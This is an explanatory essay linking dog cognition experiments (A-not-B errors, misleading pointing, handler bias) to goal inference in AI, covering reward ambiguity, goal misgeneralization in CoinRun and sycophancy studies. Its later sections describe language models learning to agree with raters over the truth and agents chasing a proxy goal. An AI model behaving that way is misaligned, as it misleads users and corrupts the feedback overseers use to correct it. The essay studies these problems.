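Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2009) gave the task to dogs in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*. According to Yong's *Dogs and babies prone to same classic mistake* (2009), a dozen adult dogs watched an experimenter hide a toy behind one of two screens. The dogs made search errors on 75% of trials when the experimenter called them by name, made eye contact and waved. The error rate fell to 39% without these signals, and to 17% when no person was involved and the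 toy moved on a transparent string. Yong points out that merely distracted dogs would have searched both places about equally, but these dogs preferred screen A.

Topál had already found that infants do better when the experimenter avoids these signals. Topál's explanation is that infants take the repeated hiding as a lesson, roughly "things like this are kept at A", and trust it over what they see next. Dogs seem to learn something else, because when a new experimenter took over before the toy moved to B, infants still made the mistake but dogs did not. Dogs may be treating the hiding as an order, which could lapse when the person who gave it leaves, while a lesson about toys should hold whoever hides them. Cognition and Culture's *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (II)* similarly ties dogs' sensitivity to particular people and to a motive to satisfy human orders. In *Generalize or Personalize*,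 dogs told not to take a treat disobeyed more often with a new person, but also after the same person briefly left the room. So any interruption may be enough to make an order lapse, and it could also break a simple habit of going to A.

Wolves did not make the dogs' mistake. Ten wolves with extensive experience with people found the object whether the person signalled, stood impassively or was absent. Topál and colleagues suggest that dogs and humans separately evolved a sensitivity to human communication. But the sample was small, and the wolves may just have wanted the object more than the dogs did. How much dogs wanted the object later turned out to affect their performance.

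### Habit, memory and a stop on the way

Two critical comments appeared in *Science* the following year. Fiset (2010), in *Comment on "Differential sensitivity to human communication"*, objected that the task was an unusual version of A-not-B and that the condition without a person was a poor control. Marshall, Passalacqua and colleagues (2010), in a comment with the same title, proposed that the errors could be explained by local enhancement, an animal's tendency to go where it has seen somebody do something. This would help to explain why dogs made more errors with a silent person than with no person. Topál, Miklósi and colleagues (2010), in *Response to comments on "Differential Sensitivity to Human Communication"*, accepted that attention and local enhancement play a part, but argued from new evidence that sensitivity to communication does too. Kis, Topál and colleagues (2012), in *Does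 the A-not-B error in adult pet dogs indicate sensitivity*, cautioned that dogs and children may make the same error for different reasons.

The procedure is one cause of the error. In some versions, when the experimenter is going to hide the toy at B, she first stops at A, shows the toy and addresses the dog there. In *Why Do Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Commit the A-not-B Search Error?*, Sümegi, Vargáné Kis and colleagues (2014) found that this stop was important for producing the error. The dog sees the toy go to B, but a few seconds earlier it saw a person draw attention to A. Dogs also made more errors when the experimenter used communicative signals than when she performed the same actions without them. Sümegi and colleagues concluded that the error reflects, at least in part, a "ready-to-obey" attitude rather than poor attention or memory.

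Memory affects how well infants search. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes an experiment in which ten-month-olds made more errors when they had to wait five seconds than when they could search at once. Dogs also have to wait while the person walks back. But they wait about as long whether or not the person has addressed them, so forgetting can't explain why the person's signals make a difference unless the signals themselves make dogs forget.

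In *Social Interaction with an “Unidentified Moving Object” Elicits A-Not-B Error*, Gergely, Compton and colleagues (2016) divided 48 dogs into three groups and replaced the person with a remote-controlled toy car for two of them. The first group spent two minutes playing ball with a person. The second met a car that responded to the dog's attention by fetching a ball out of a cage, and the third watched a car drive round the room without responding to them. Each dog's partner then hid a ball twice at A, twice at B and once more at A, beeping or calling "Look here" along the way. On the B trials, the partner always stopped at A first.

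In the group with the person, 88% of dogs chose correctly on both of the first A trials and then chose wrongly on at least one B trial. The figure was 69% with the helpful car and 31% with the unresponsive one. Both cars beeped and stopped at A in the same way, so the stop can't fully explain the errors. But the difference between the two car groups on the first B trial was not quite reliable, and only the dogs with the helpful car had been getting a ball during their two minutes with it. If the effect is real, it doesn't depend on anything specifically human, and two minutes with a helpful machine may be enough for a dog to start taking its signals seriously.

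In *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs*, Dobos, Lugosi and Pongrácz (2025) removed the stop at A. The experimenter walked to one hiding place, put the reward behind the screen and came straight back. The 75 dogs belonged either to cooperative breeds, such as herding dogs and gundogs, which people bred to work under close direction, or to independent breeds, such as terriers and sled dogs. The experimenter addressed some dogs by name in a friendly, high-pitched voice. With others she recited a short poem in a neutral tone, but looked at them just as much.

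Nearly all the dogs chose correctly on the two A trials. On the first B trial, every cooperative-breed dog that had heard the poem chose correctly, while the other three groups performed at chance. The two cooperative-breed groups differed only in the voice they heard, so this is good evidence that being addressed can make a dog search in the wrong place.

The independent breeds made their mistakes with either voice. Those that heard the poem looked away for longer on trials they got wrong, so they had probably missed where the reward went and gone back to where they last found it. If so, some dogs made the error because they were paying close attention to the person, and others because they were distracted. *You talkin' to me?* (Dobos and Pongrácz, 2024) also suggests that attention matters. In its experiment, 70 dogs had to find their way round a V-shaped fence to a reward. Dogs from cooperative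 breeds got faster after a person showed them the way, whether she spoke to them or recited a poem, but dogs from independent breeds did not. Dogs that watched her for longer were more successful.

A drop to chance accuracy is harder to interpret than the 75% error rate in the 2009 experiment, because half the dogs may have learned a rule about A, or all of them may have been guessing. Dobos, Lugosi and Pongrácz found that dogs chose just as quickly when they were wrong as when they were right, and changed direction no more often, so the dogs don't seem to have been hesitating between the two places. But speed is a poor measure of confidence, because a dog that isn't thinking about the choice will also be quick.

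Habit alone can produce the same error. *Dogs’ insensitivity to scaffolding behaviour in an A-not-B task* reports an experiment in which dogs learned to reach a treat through a gap. On the first trial after the gap moved, most went to where it had been. It made no difference whether a person pointed at the new gap or demonstrated the new route. These dogs ignored a person's help in favour of the old route, so they were not trusting the person over what they could see. All of them had stopped making the mistake by the last trial.

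### Pointing at an empty bowl

Experimenters can test this more directly by pointing at the wrong container. In 2003, Szetei and colleagues found that dogs relied more on a person's pointing than on their own sense of smell. In the same study, dogs that had seen food go into one of two bowls chose that bowl when no one pointed, but lost this preference when the experimenter pointed at the empty one.

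The result with smell is the less surprising of the two because dogs in the ordinary object-choice task rarely find food by smell, even when nobody is pointing. A dog that follows a misleading point may therefore not have noticed any evidence against it. A dog that has watched the food go into a bowl has much better evidence. Those dogs lost their preference for that bowl, but this doesn't show that they followed the point, since they may have been torn between the person and their own memory.

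Dogs will also follow misleading points repeatedly. Johnston, Huang and Santos (2018), in *Dogs do not demonstrate a human-like bias to defer to communicative cues*, review experiments in which dogs kept following a person who pointed at the wrong cup for ten trials, without ever getting a reward. In one study, dogs needed 160 to 200 trials to learn to avoid the cup that a misleading person indicated, but fewer to learn to ignore a misleading object. Three-year-old children similarly keep believing a person who gives them the wrong location of a sticker, but soon stop trusting an arrow that does the same. Typically, though, the experimenter had hidden the food out of the dogs' sight, so they began each trial with no other evidence about where it was.

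In 2013, Scheider, Kaminski, Call and Tomasello had a person point at an empty cup in front of dogs, some of which knew that the food was in the other cup. Those dogs ignored the pointing, whether or not the person stayed in the room to watch. In a second experiment, dogs followed a young child's pointing as often as an adult's. The researchers concluded that dogs don't take pointing as a command to go to a place. The first experiment is better evidence for this than the second, since a dog might be as willing to obey a child as an adult.

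A 2011 study by Kupán and colleagues, which Marshall-Pescini's team describes, suggests the opposite. Dogs chose a container they could see was empty more often after a communicative demonstration than after a non-communicative one, but only if the experimenter stayed with them. This looks more like obedience than belief, because if the dogs had believed the demonstration, it shouldn't have mattered whether the experimenter left. One possible reason for the conflict is that Kupán and colleagues hid toys. A dog wants food whether or not anybody is there, but it may see a hidden toy as part of a game with the person.

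Johnston and colleagues tried to separate obedience from trust by having two people disagree. Two women sat behind two cups. One, the Knower, faced forward while a third person hid a treat in the cup in front of her. The other, the Guesser, had her back turned. Each woman then indicated her own cup, so the dog could disregard one person and still follow the other. In a similar game, four-year-olds choose the Knower's cup when both people grasp their cups or put a marker on them, but choose at random when both point, which seems to make them forget who knows what.

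There were 40 dogs in each of two experiments. On half the trials, a screen kept them from seeing where the treat went.

| How the two people indicated their cups | Correct when the dog saw the hiding | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Both pointed (first experiment) | 86% | 58% |
| Both placed a wooden block (first experiment) | 76% | 36% |
| Both pointed or both grasped (second experiment) | 83% | 55% |

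Pointing did not mislead the dogs as it misleads children. If anything, dogs did better with pointing than with blocks, and in the second experiment, whether the women pointed or grasped made no reliable difference. The 58% and 55% scores are only slightly better than chance, so they are weak evidence that dogs worked out which woman knew where the food was. The 36% score probably reflects a flaw in the method. The Guesser had to turn round just before the dog chose, and the movement may have drawn the dogs to her side.

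The trials in which dogs saw the food being hidden test more directly whether dogs trust their own eyes. The dogs mostly went to the food even though a person was pointing at the other cup. But another person was pointing at the food, so a dog that took both gestures as orders could obey one of them and still eat. Johnston and colleagues designed the experiment to avoid making dogs disobey a single person. It therefore shows that dogs lack a particular childlike form of trust, but not whether they take pointing as an order.

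### Choosing the smaller meal

Other experiments show that dogs, which usually prefer a larger amount of food to a smaller one, can lose this preference when their owner or a stranger makes a fuss over the smaller amount. Marshall-Pescini, Passalacqua and colleagues (2012), in *Do Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) Make Counterproductive Choices*, investigated which part of the fuss matters. They analysed the choices of 137 dogs between a plate with one piece of food and a plate with six. When nobody interfered, 73% of the dogs picked the larger amount on at least four of six trials.

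The experimenter then showed interest in the single piece, in a different way for each group, before turning her back and letting the dog choose. Dogs chose the larger amount less often than before if she had picked up the piece and held it near her mouth, whether silently or while looking at the dog and saying "Oh wow, this is good". Walking up to the plate and crouching beside it had no such effect, even when she added only the friendly voice or only the glances. Dogs that got both chose the larger amount less often than dogs that nobody had tried to influence, but not reliably less often than they themselves had before. The difference between the groups arose partly because the uninfluenced dogs improved with practice.

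Two of the controls show that the effect doesn't come only from drawing the dog's attention. Dogs kept their preference for the large plate when a hidden person lifted the piece with a fishing rod and dropped it back on the small plate. They also kept it when the experimenter moved an empty hand from the plate to her mouth, although they watched this about as much as they watched her pick up the food. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues suggest that dogs may take picking up food as an offer, or that they recognise grasping as intentional. Local enhancement, which members of the same team had proposed to explain the A-not-B error, fits these results poorly, because dogs that saw the experimenter only approach the small plate got better at choosing the large one.

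If the dogs took the gesture as an offer, they may not have misunderstood the person. People who pick up a piece of food in front of a dog usually mean the dog to have it. The dogs' own evidence was also weaker than it sounds, since nearly a quarter of them had shown no preference between one piece and six when nobody interfered.

Psychologists call it over-imitation when children copy steps that plainly do nothing, such as tapping a box before opening it. Johnston and colleagues cite their own 2017 study as evidence that dogs stop following a demonstration once they find a more efficient solution. But in 2018, Huber and colleagues reported that about half of the dogs they tested copied a useless action, touching coloured dots on a wall, after their owner had done it on the way to some food. In a later experiment, far fewer dogs copied a stranger. The studies may therefore conflict because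 of who gave the demonstration. A dog that copies its owner may think the dots matter, but it may also enjoy doing what its owner does, and the detour to the wall takes only a few seconds.

### When the handler is wrong

Police forces and armies rely on dogs because dogs have a better sense of smell than people, so it would matter a great deal if a handler's beliefs could override what a dog smells. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 teams of handlers and dogs trained to find drugs or explosives. Each team did eight short searches in places that contained neither. The researchers told the handlers that, in some searches, a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. In some searches they also hid food or toys to attract the dogs.

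The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. In the searches with a paper marker, they reported more alerts at the marker than anywhere else, and the marker influenced where the alerts occurred more than the food and toys did. The average number of alerts didn't depend on whether there was a marker, so the handlers' beliefs affected where a dog seemed to find something more than how often it did.

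Critics object that the handlers decided what counted as an alert. A handler who expects to find drugs beside a paper marker may report an alert when the dog only stops to sniff, and then the mistake is the handler's. The searches also had no real target, so the experiment doesn't show how well these teams find one. If the dogs did alert at the markers, they may have been responding to a handler who slowed down or stared, much as Clever Hans responded to his questioners. They need not have believed there was a scent. Handlers often reward alerts in training, so a dog may simply have learned that alerting where its handler seems to want it to brings a reward.

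### What a wrong choice costs

A dog often loses little by going to the wrong place. Gergely's and Dobos's teams both let the dogs keep searching until they found the reward, so a dog that went to A first lost only a few seconds. A dog that was almost certain the ball was elsewhere might still go to A if it cared a little about doing what the person seemed to want.

Suppose a dog is 95% sure that a ball is at B, but a person seems to want the dog to go to A. Doing what the person seems to want is worth 2 units to the dog, and a wasted trip loses it 1 unit. The expected value of going to A is 2 − 0.95, or 1.05, compared with −0.05 for B, so the dog does better at A. Now suppose that a wrong first choice means losing the ball, a loss of 10 units instead of 1. The expected value of going to A is then 2 − 9.5, or −7.5, compared with −0.5 for B. The dog should now go to B, although its belief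 about the ball hasn't changed. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why an experimenter can't read a dog's belief directly from its choice. AI models that agree with their raters raise a similar problem, although the dog researchers don't draw that comparison.

Dogs that badly want the ball seem to behave differently. Sümegi and colleagues found that the dogs keenest to retrieve it mostly ignored the experimenter's signals and went to the right place. Perhaps all the dogs knew where the ball was and the keenest cared more about getting it, or perhaps the keenest just watched it more closely. Dogs in the 2013 pointing study ignored the point when they knew where the food was, which also fits the idea that dogs obey less when obeying would mean losing something they want. But the dogs that chose one piece of food over six gave up five pieces, so this idea can't explain every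 result.

The A-not-B error also tends to be short-lived. In the experiment by Dobos, Lugosi and Pongrácz, all four groups were back above chance on the second B trial, after finding the reward there once. Gergely's dogs took longer, and every group was still at chance on the second B trial. A dog that firmly believed the person was telling it to search at A should have kept searching there longer, since finding a ball at B is little evidence of what the person wanted. The dogs seem to have held their interpretation of the person only weakly, if they had one. Dogs persisted longest, for ten trials or more, in experiments where they never saw where the food went.

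## Goals that the training examples cannot tell apart

A learner can infer the wrong goal without any mistake in reasoning if two goals predict the same thing in every case it has seen. If an owner only ever points at toys that stay put, the dog can't tell whether pointing means the toy or the place. A machine can have the same problem even after millions of examples.

### One swap and a thousand repeats

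Suppose a learner watches which choice pleases a person who points. The learner assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the person means the place" and 0.1 to "the person means the object". Under each hypothesis, the choice that matches it has a 0.95 probability of being the one that pleases the person, and the other choice has a 0.05 probability.

While the toys stay where they are, both hypotheses predict the same choice, so the probabilities stay at 0.9 for "place" and 0.1 for "object". If the toys change places and the person is pleased with the object, the learner multiplies 0.9 by 0.05 and 0.1 by 0.95, which gives 0.045 and 0.095. Dividing each by their sum lowers the probability of "place" to about 0.32.

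| What the learner has seen | Place | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 trials in which the toys stay put | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus one swap that favours the object | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| The same, plus a second such swap | 0.02 | 0.98 |

More examples that fit both goals don't help the learner choose between them, but two swaps nearly settle the question. Even a learner that initially gave "place" a probability of 0.999 would lower it to about 0.13 after only three swaps.

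Testing the learner on ordinary cases won't reveal the problem, because it predicts those well. Someone has to think of the other possible goal and set up a case where the two goals would lead to different actions. This is easy when the two goals are a place and an object, but a ball on the left may also be the red thing, the round thing and the thing nearest the door, and each of these is another possible goal.

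### Many rewards for one behaviour

Engineers found the same ambiguity when they began to infer goals by calculation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gives the set of all reward functions for which a given way of behaving is the best possible. If a person always turns left at a junction, a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right explains this, but so does 100 for left and 3 for right. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because then no action is better than any other.

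Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best. More varied evidence removes some of the rest. Someone who turns left to get to a bakery will turn right if the bakery moves to the right, but someone who turns left because they like the shady street will keep turning left.

In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer who knows how a person plans can resolve the ambiguity. They assumed that the person favours better options but chooses with some randomness. The observer can then recover the reward by watching the person pursue the same goal in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience. In practice, though, observers don't know how real people plan.

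### When the person may be irrational

Every evening a woman sets her alarm for 6 a.m., but she always sleeps until eight. She may want to get up early and fail, as most people would conclude, or she may enjoy setting alarms and sleeping late, and succeed every day. Both explanations predict her behaviour equally well, however long anyone watches her.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this problem is general. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill and biases. The planner turns R into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An explanation of the person is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. The observer is assumed to know the whole policy from the start, so it has nothing more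 to learn from watching the person.

The paper's first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. The paper then constructs specific pairs of planners and reward functions.

| Planner | Reward | What this would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and this is just what she does |
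| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always chooses the worst option |
| The true planner, reversed | The true reward, reversed | She wants to get up late and is bad at it in just the way that makes her look as if she wants to get up early |

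The last row works because the reversed planner treats every reward as its opposite. If it receives the opposite of the true reward, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity, which scientists usually use to reject absurd explanations, can't rule out these absurd-looking ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the behaviour the pair explains, so no pair that explains the woman's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the first three pairs in the table, so those pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from the exact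 opposite.

The true explanation is probably more complicated than the first three, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of people who offer more or less money for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full record of people's behavior would include the prices they offered, but not how much of each price was a mistake.

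This last step is an argument rather than a proof, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. The results also depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would already need to know that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

The result also shows that swaps helped the learner in the toy example only because it assumed that people are usually pleased when they get what they want. If the learner also considered that the person might want the place but cheer at the wrong choices, a swap could not distinguish this from the person wanting the object. Asking the person wouldn't solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume something about when people report their wishes accurately.

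### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People often agree when they infer someone else's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call "normative assumptions". They hope that an observer given a few of these assumptions and enough data could work out the rest. Their theorems show that an observer needs some assumptions, but not that it needs many.

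A poker game illustrates one kind of assumption that inferring goals can require. Only one unlikely hand could beat Alice's, but Bob is playing as if he holds that hand. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, yet each leads her to call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could look inside to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even then, they would have to assume that the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "behaviour" really represent those things.

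The optimistic view is probably right about everyday goals. An observer who assumes that people mostly want to be fed, safe and in the right place will seldom be far wrong, and Cao and colleagues show how much one assumption about planning can help. But the assumption has to be roughly true. Many methods assume that people make mistakes at random, but the woman with the alarm makes the same mistake every morning, so an observer using such a method will soon become sure that she wants to sleep until eight. In 2015, Evans and colleagues built models that infer particular biases and preferences together, which helps if the model includes the person's bias.

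People's assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which choice in a gamble was rational. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. So it isn't obvious whose assumptions a machine should have. A machine also can't tell from the behaviour alone that its assumptions are wrong, since a wrong explanation can predict the behaviour as well as the right one.

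### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

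The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues' test has the same design as the swap test, though they don't discuss dogs.

The agent, however, wasn't inferring what anybody wanted. Training adjusted a neural network until it scored well, and the network came to behave as if its goal were to go right. Langosco and colleagues do compare the two problems, noting that inverse reinforcement learning often can't identify the true reward, and that something similar happens in ordinary reinforcement learning when other features of the environment are correlated with the reward.

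The researchers also had to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, so they faced the same ambiguity. If an agent runs to the end of a level, its goal may be to move right or to reach the wall there. Further experiments favoured moving right. But the agent's critic, a separate component that predicts future reward, had learned to assign high value to a location instead. There may therefore be more than one correct answer about what the agent's goal was.

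When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin, and more such levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

In a second game, with less encouraging results, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around the corner. The agents kept going to the corner unless the region was quite large, even though this no longer led reliably to the cheese. A learner that applied Bayes' rule to the two goals would have stopped favoring the corner at a smaller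 region size. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever goal is easier, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or brings rewards more often.

In another maze, the agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't clear that this was a mistake. The target in training was always both yellow and a diagonal line, so a person who had seen only the training mazes couldn't have said which one the designers wanted.

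Later methods have reduced the problem in CoinRun and similar games. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after continuing to learn on the test levels, without any information about rewards there. The agent could learn from those levels that the coin and the right-hand end are different things, but not which of the two the designers intended, so something else in the method must have favoured the coin.

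*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes which levels the agent trains on. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that runs past coins to reach the end of the level has little regret when the coin is at the end and a lot when it is elsewhere. Concentrating training on high-regret levels therefore gives the agent more levels that distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end, without a person having to think of them. The method depends on a score that is correct even in unusual levels, which is easy to define when the goal is to get a coin.

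### Woodward's test for neural networks

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts for machines Woodward's experiment, in which infants watched a person reach for one of two toys before the toys switched places. Its short animations, seen from above, show a simple shape moving around a grid. In eight videos, the shape goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. Then the objects switch places. A model passes if its prediction error is larger when the shape goes to the other object, now in the old place, than when it goes to the original object in its new place. A model that guesses will pass 50% of the time.

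The researchers tested three networks. Two contained a recurrent network, which processes a video in sequence. These scored 48.3% and 47.6%, and mostly predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. The third, a simpler network that learned to imitate the shape's movements, scored 26.3%. A score that far below chance means it usually predicted that the shape would return to the old place.

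The eight videos don't show whether the shape's goal is the object or the place, so the network had to rely on its earlier training. That training included 10,000 videos in which a shape consistently chose one of two nearby objects in varying places, so the network had seen examples that distinguished the two goals. But the shapes in those videos hardly moved across the grid, and the network didn't apply what it had learned to longer journeys. Examples that distinguish two goals in one setting may not help a learner distinguish them in another if it treats the two settings as different problems.

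Infants did better on this task. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the videos to 11-month-olds, who looked longer when the shape went to the other object. The result held in a second experiment with 48 infants, though only just. The infants had seen the same ambiguous videos, so their expectation must have come from something they already knew or assumed. But on another of the benchmark's tests, they showed no sign of expecting different shapes to have different preferences.

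| System | Year | Score on the object-or-place task |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network that imitates actions | 2021 | 26.3% |
| Recurrent network that imitates actions | 2021 | 48.3% |
| Recurrent network that predicts video | 2021 | 47.6% |
| Video transformer | 2022 | 80.8% |
| Bayesian model | 2022 | 99.7% |
| IRENE, a network that receives objects and their positions | 2023 | 48.5% |

Hein and Diepold's *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* introduced the video transformer and found that it matched infants more closely than the earlier networks did, though it still had trouble linking a preference to a particular shape. *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, which was much better at linking preferences to shapes but was back at chance on objects and places. Progress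 on one part of goal inference evidently doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) reports the nearly perfect score. Its model is built on the assumption that a shape prefers some objects to others, and it estimates the preference from the shape's choices. Suppose the model's prior is equivalent to one earlier trip to each of two objects. After the shape makes eight more trips to the blue object, the count is nine trips to blue out of ten, so the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the next trip will be to blue, wherever the blue object is.

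This shows how much a correct assumption can help, but the comparison with the networks isn't quite fair. The Bayesian model received the exact position of everything instead of pictures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tuned its measure of surprise on artificial data. Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison because, they say, that data resembled the test. The model succeeds because the shapes' goals in the benchmark are objects. If the goals had been places, the model's list of possible goals would not have included the right one.

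*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) described AI models as often expecting actions to aim at locations. That description fits networks trained only on videos like these, but it is a poor guide to models trained on huge collections of text and images. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that such models already did well on tests of understanding intentions but poorly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position. Their tests differed from the benchmark, so the scores aren't comparable.

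### Saying what is true and saying what the rater believes

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and making the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Whenever the rater is right, the goals "say what is true" and "say what the rater believes" lead to the same answer, just as "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" led to the same behavior during training in CoinRun.

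But approval is harder to fix. In CoinRun, the levels with a moved coin rewarded the agent for choosing the coin, whereas a rater who is wrong approves the false answer. Suppose a rater is right on 95 of 100 questions and approves only the answers that match their beliefs. A model that tells the truth gets approval 95 times, and one that repeats the rater's beliefs gets it 100 times.

The earlier arithmetic applies here too, but the cases that distinguish the two goals now favour the wrong one. Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.9 that truth earns approval and 0.1 that agreement does. Its probability for truth will fall to 0.32 after one false answer wins approval, and to 0.02 after two. Training on high regret wouldn't help either if approval supplied the score, because a model that always agrees would have no regret. This is simplified, since raters can look things up and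 often reward an answer that corrects them.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. To measure it, researchers need cases where the correct answer differs from the one the user wants, such as a question from a user who states a mistaken belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews the early results. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then tested whether five assistants gave answers that matched users' views, deferred to users on matters of fact, or copied users' mistakes.

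Newer tests look at longer conversations and at matters other than facts. SYCON Bench (2025) measures how soon and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure. ELEPHANT (2026) measures social sycophancy, which is excessive support for how users want to see themselves. Another 2025 study, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that the context of a conversation often increases sycophancy. That makes sense if the model is following the user's beliefs, because the context can reveal what they are. *Pander Score* also cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

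These findings fit the idea that models learn to please people, but approval may not be the only cause, because the text models first learn from also contains many people agreeing with each other. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines when in training the behaviour arises, which matters because better raters can't remove a habit that didn't come from ratings.

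A model that agrees with a false statement may know the statement is false, just as a dog may go to the wrong screen while knowing where the ball is. If a model gives the right answer and drops it when the user objects, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. But the model may have treated the objection as evidence, which is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user who is right 80% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model should now be about 69% sure, so it should keep its answer. If the user were right 95% of the time, it should change its answer.

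Training a model never to give way to users would therefore replace one wrong goal with another. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this and argues that a model should still be able to learn from a user who is right. "Stand firm" and "believe the better evidence" lead to the same answer whenever the user is wrong, so training has to include users who are right as well. SycoBench-600, another test from 2026, measures both how sycophantic assistants are and how selectively they accept corrections.

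Approval is also an unreliable guide because a machine can change what people approve of. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a March 2026 *Science* paper that found sycophantic AI makes people more dependent and less inclined to act for the good of others. If those people then rate the AI's answers, the AI has partly shaped the approval that is supposed to correct it.

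For questions with checkable answers, developers can separate truth from agreement by giving raters the correct answer or by scoring the model against it directly. This is much harder when someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother.

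## Learners that have no concept of the true goal

A learner that has confused two goals can correct the mistake when it sees a case that distinguishes them, as long as it considers both goals possible. If its hypothesis space doesn't include the true goal, more evidence tends to make it surer of whichever wrong goal fits best.

### A hundred pointing gestures

Suppose a person points at one of two toys 100 times and always means the toy. On 20 of those trials, the toys swap places after the gesture. The learner goes to the indicated place every time and gets a treat only if the right toy is there. It considers only two hypotheses: "go to the indicated place", under which it gets a treat there with probability 0.9, and "the gesture means nothing", under which that probability is 0.5.

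The learner succeeds 80 times and fails 20 times. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of "place" by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the learner starts with even odds, it ends with

1.8^80 × 0.2^20 ≈ 2.8 million to one.

The learner is now almost certain of something false, and it has gone to the wrong toy every time the toys changed places. Another 100 trials like these would raise the odds it gives this false belief to nearly eight trillion to one without improving its choices.

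No number of swaps can teach the learner that the gesture means the toy, because it never formed that hypothesis. If it had considered "the gesture means the toy", even with a prior of one in a billion and the same 0.9 reliability, each swap would have multiplied that hypothesis's odds relative to "place" by nine, and it would have been ahead after ten swaps.

The copying experiment suggested that dogs can consider the hypothesis that a person's goal involves an object, but give it a low prior probability. It is still unknown whether the same is true when dogs interpret pointing.

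### The nearest wrong answer

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's posterior eventually concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, even when every hypothesis is false. The set depends on the model, what the prior allows and the process that produces the data. If the model is correct, the set contains only the truth.

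The usual way to describe the set is that it contains the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would:

D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

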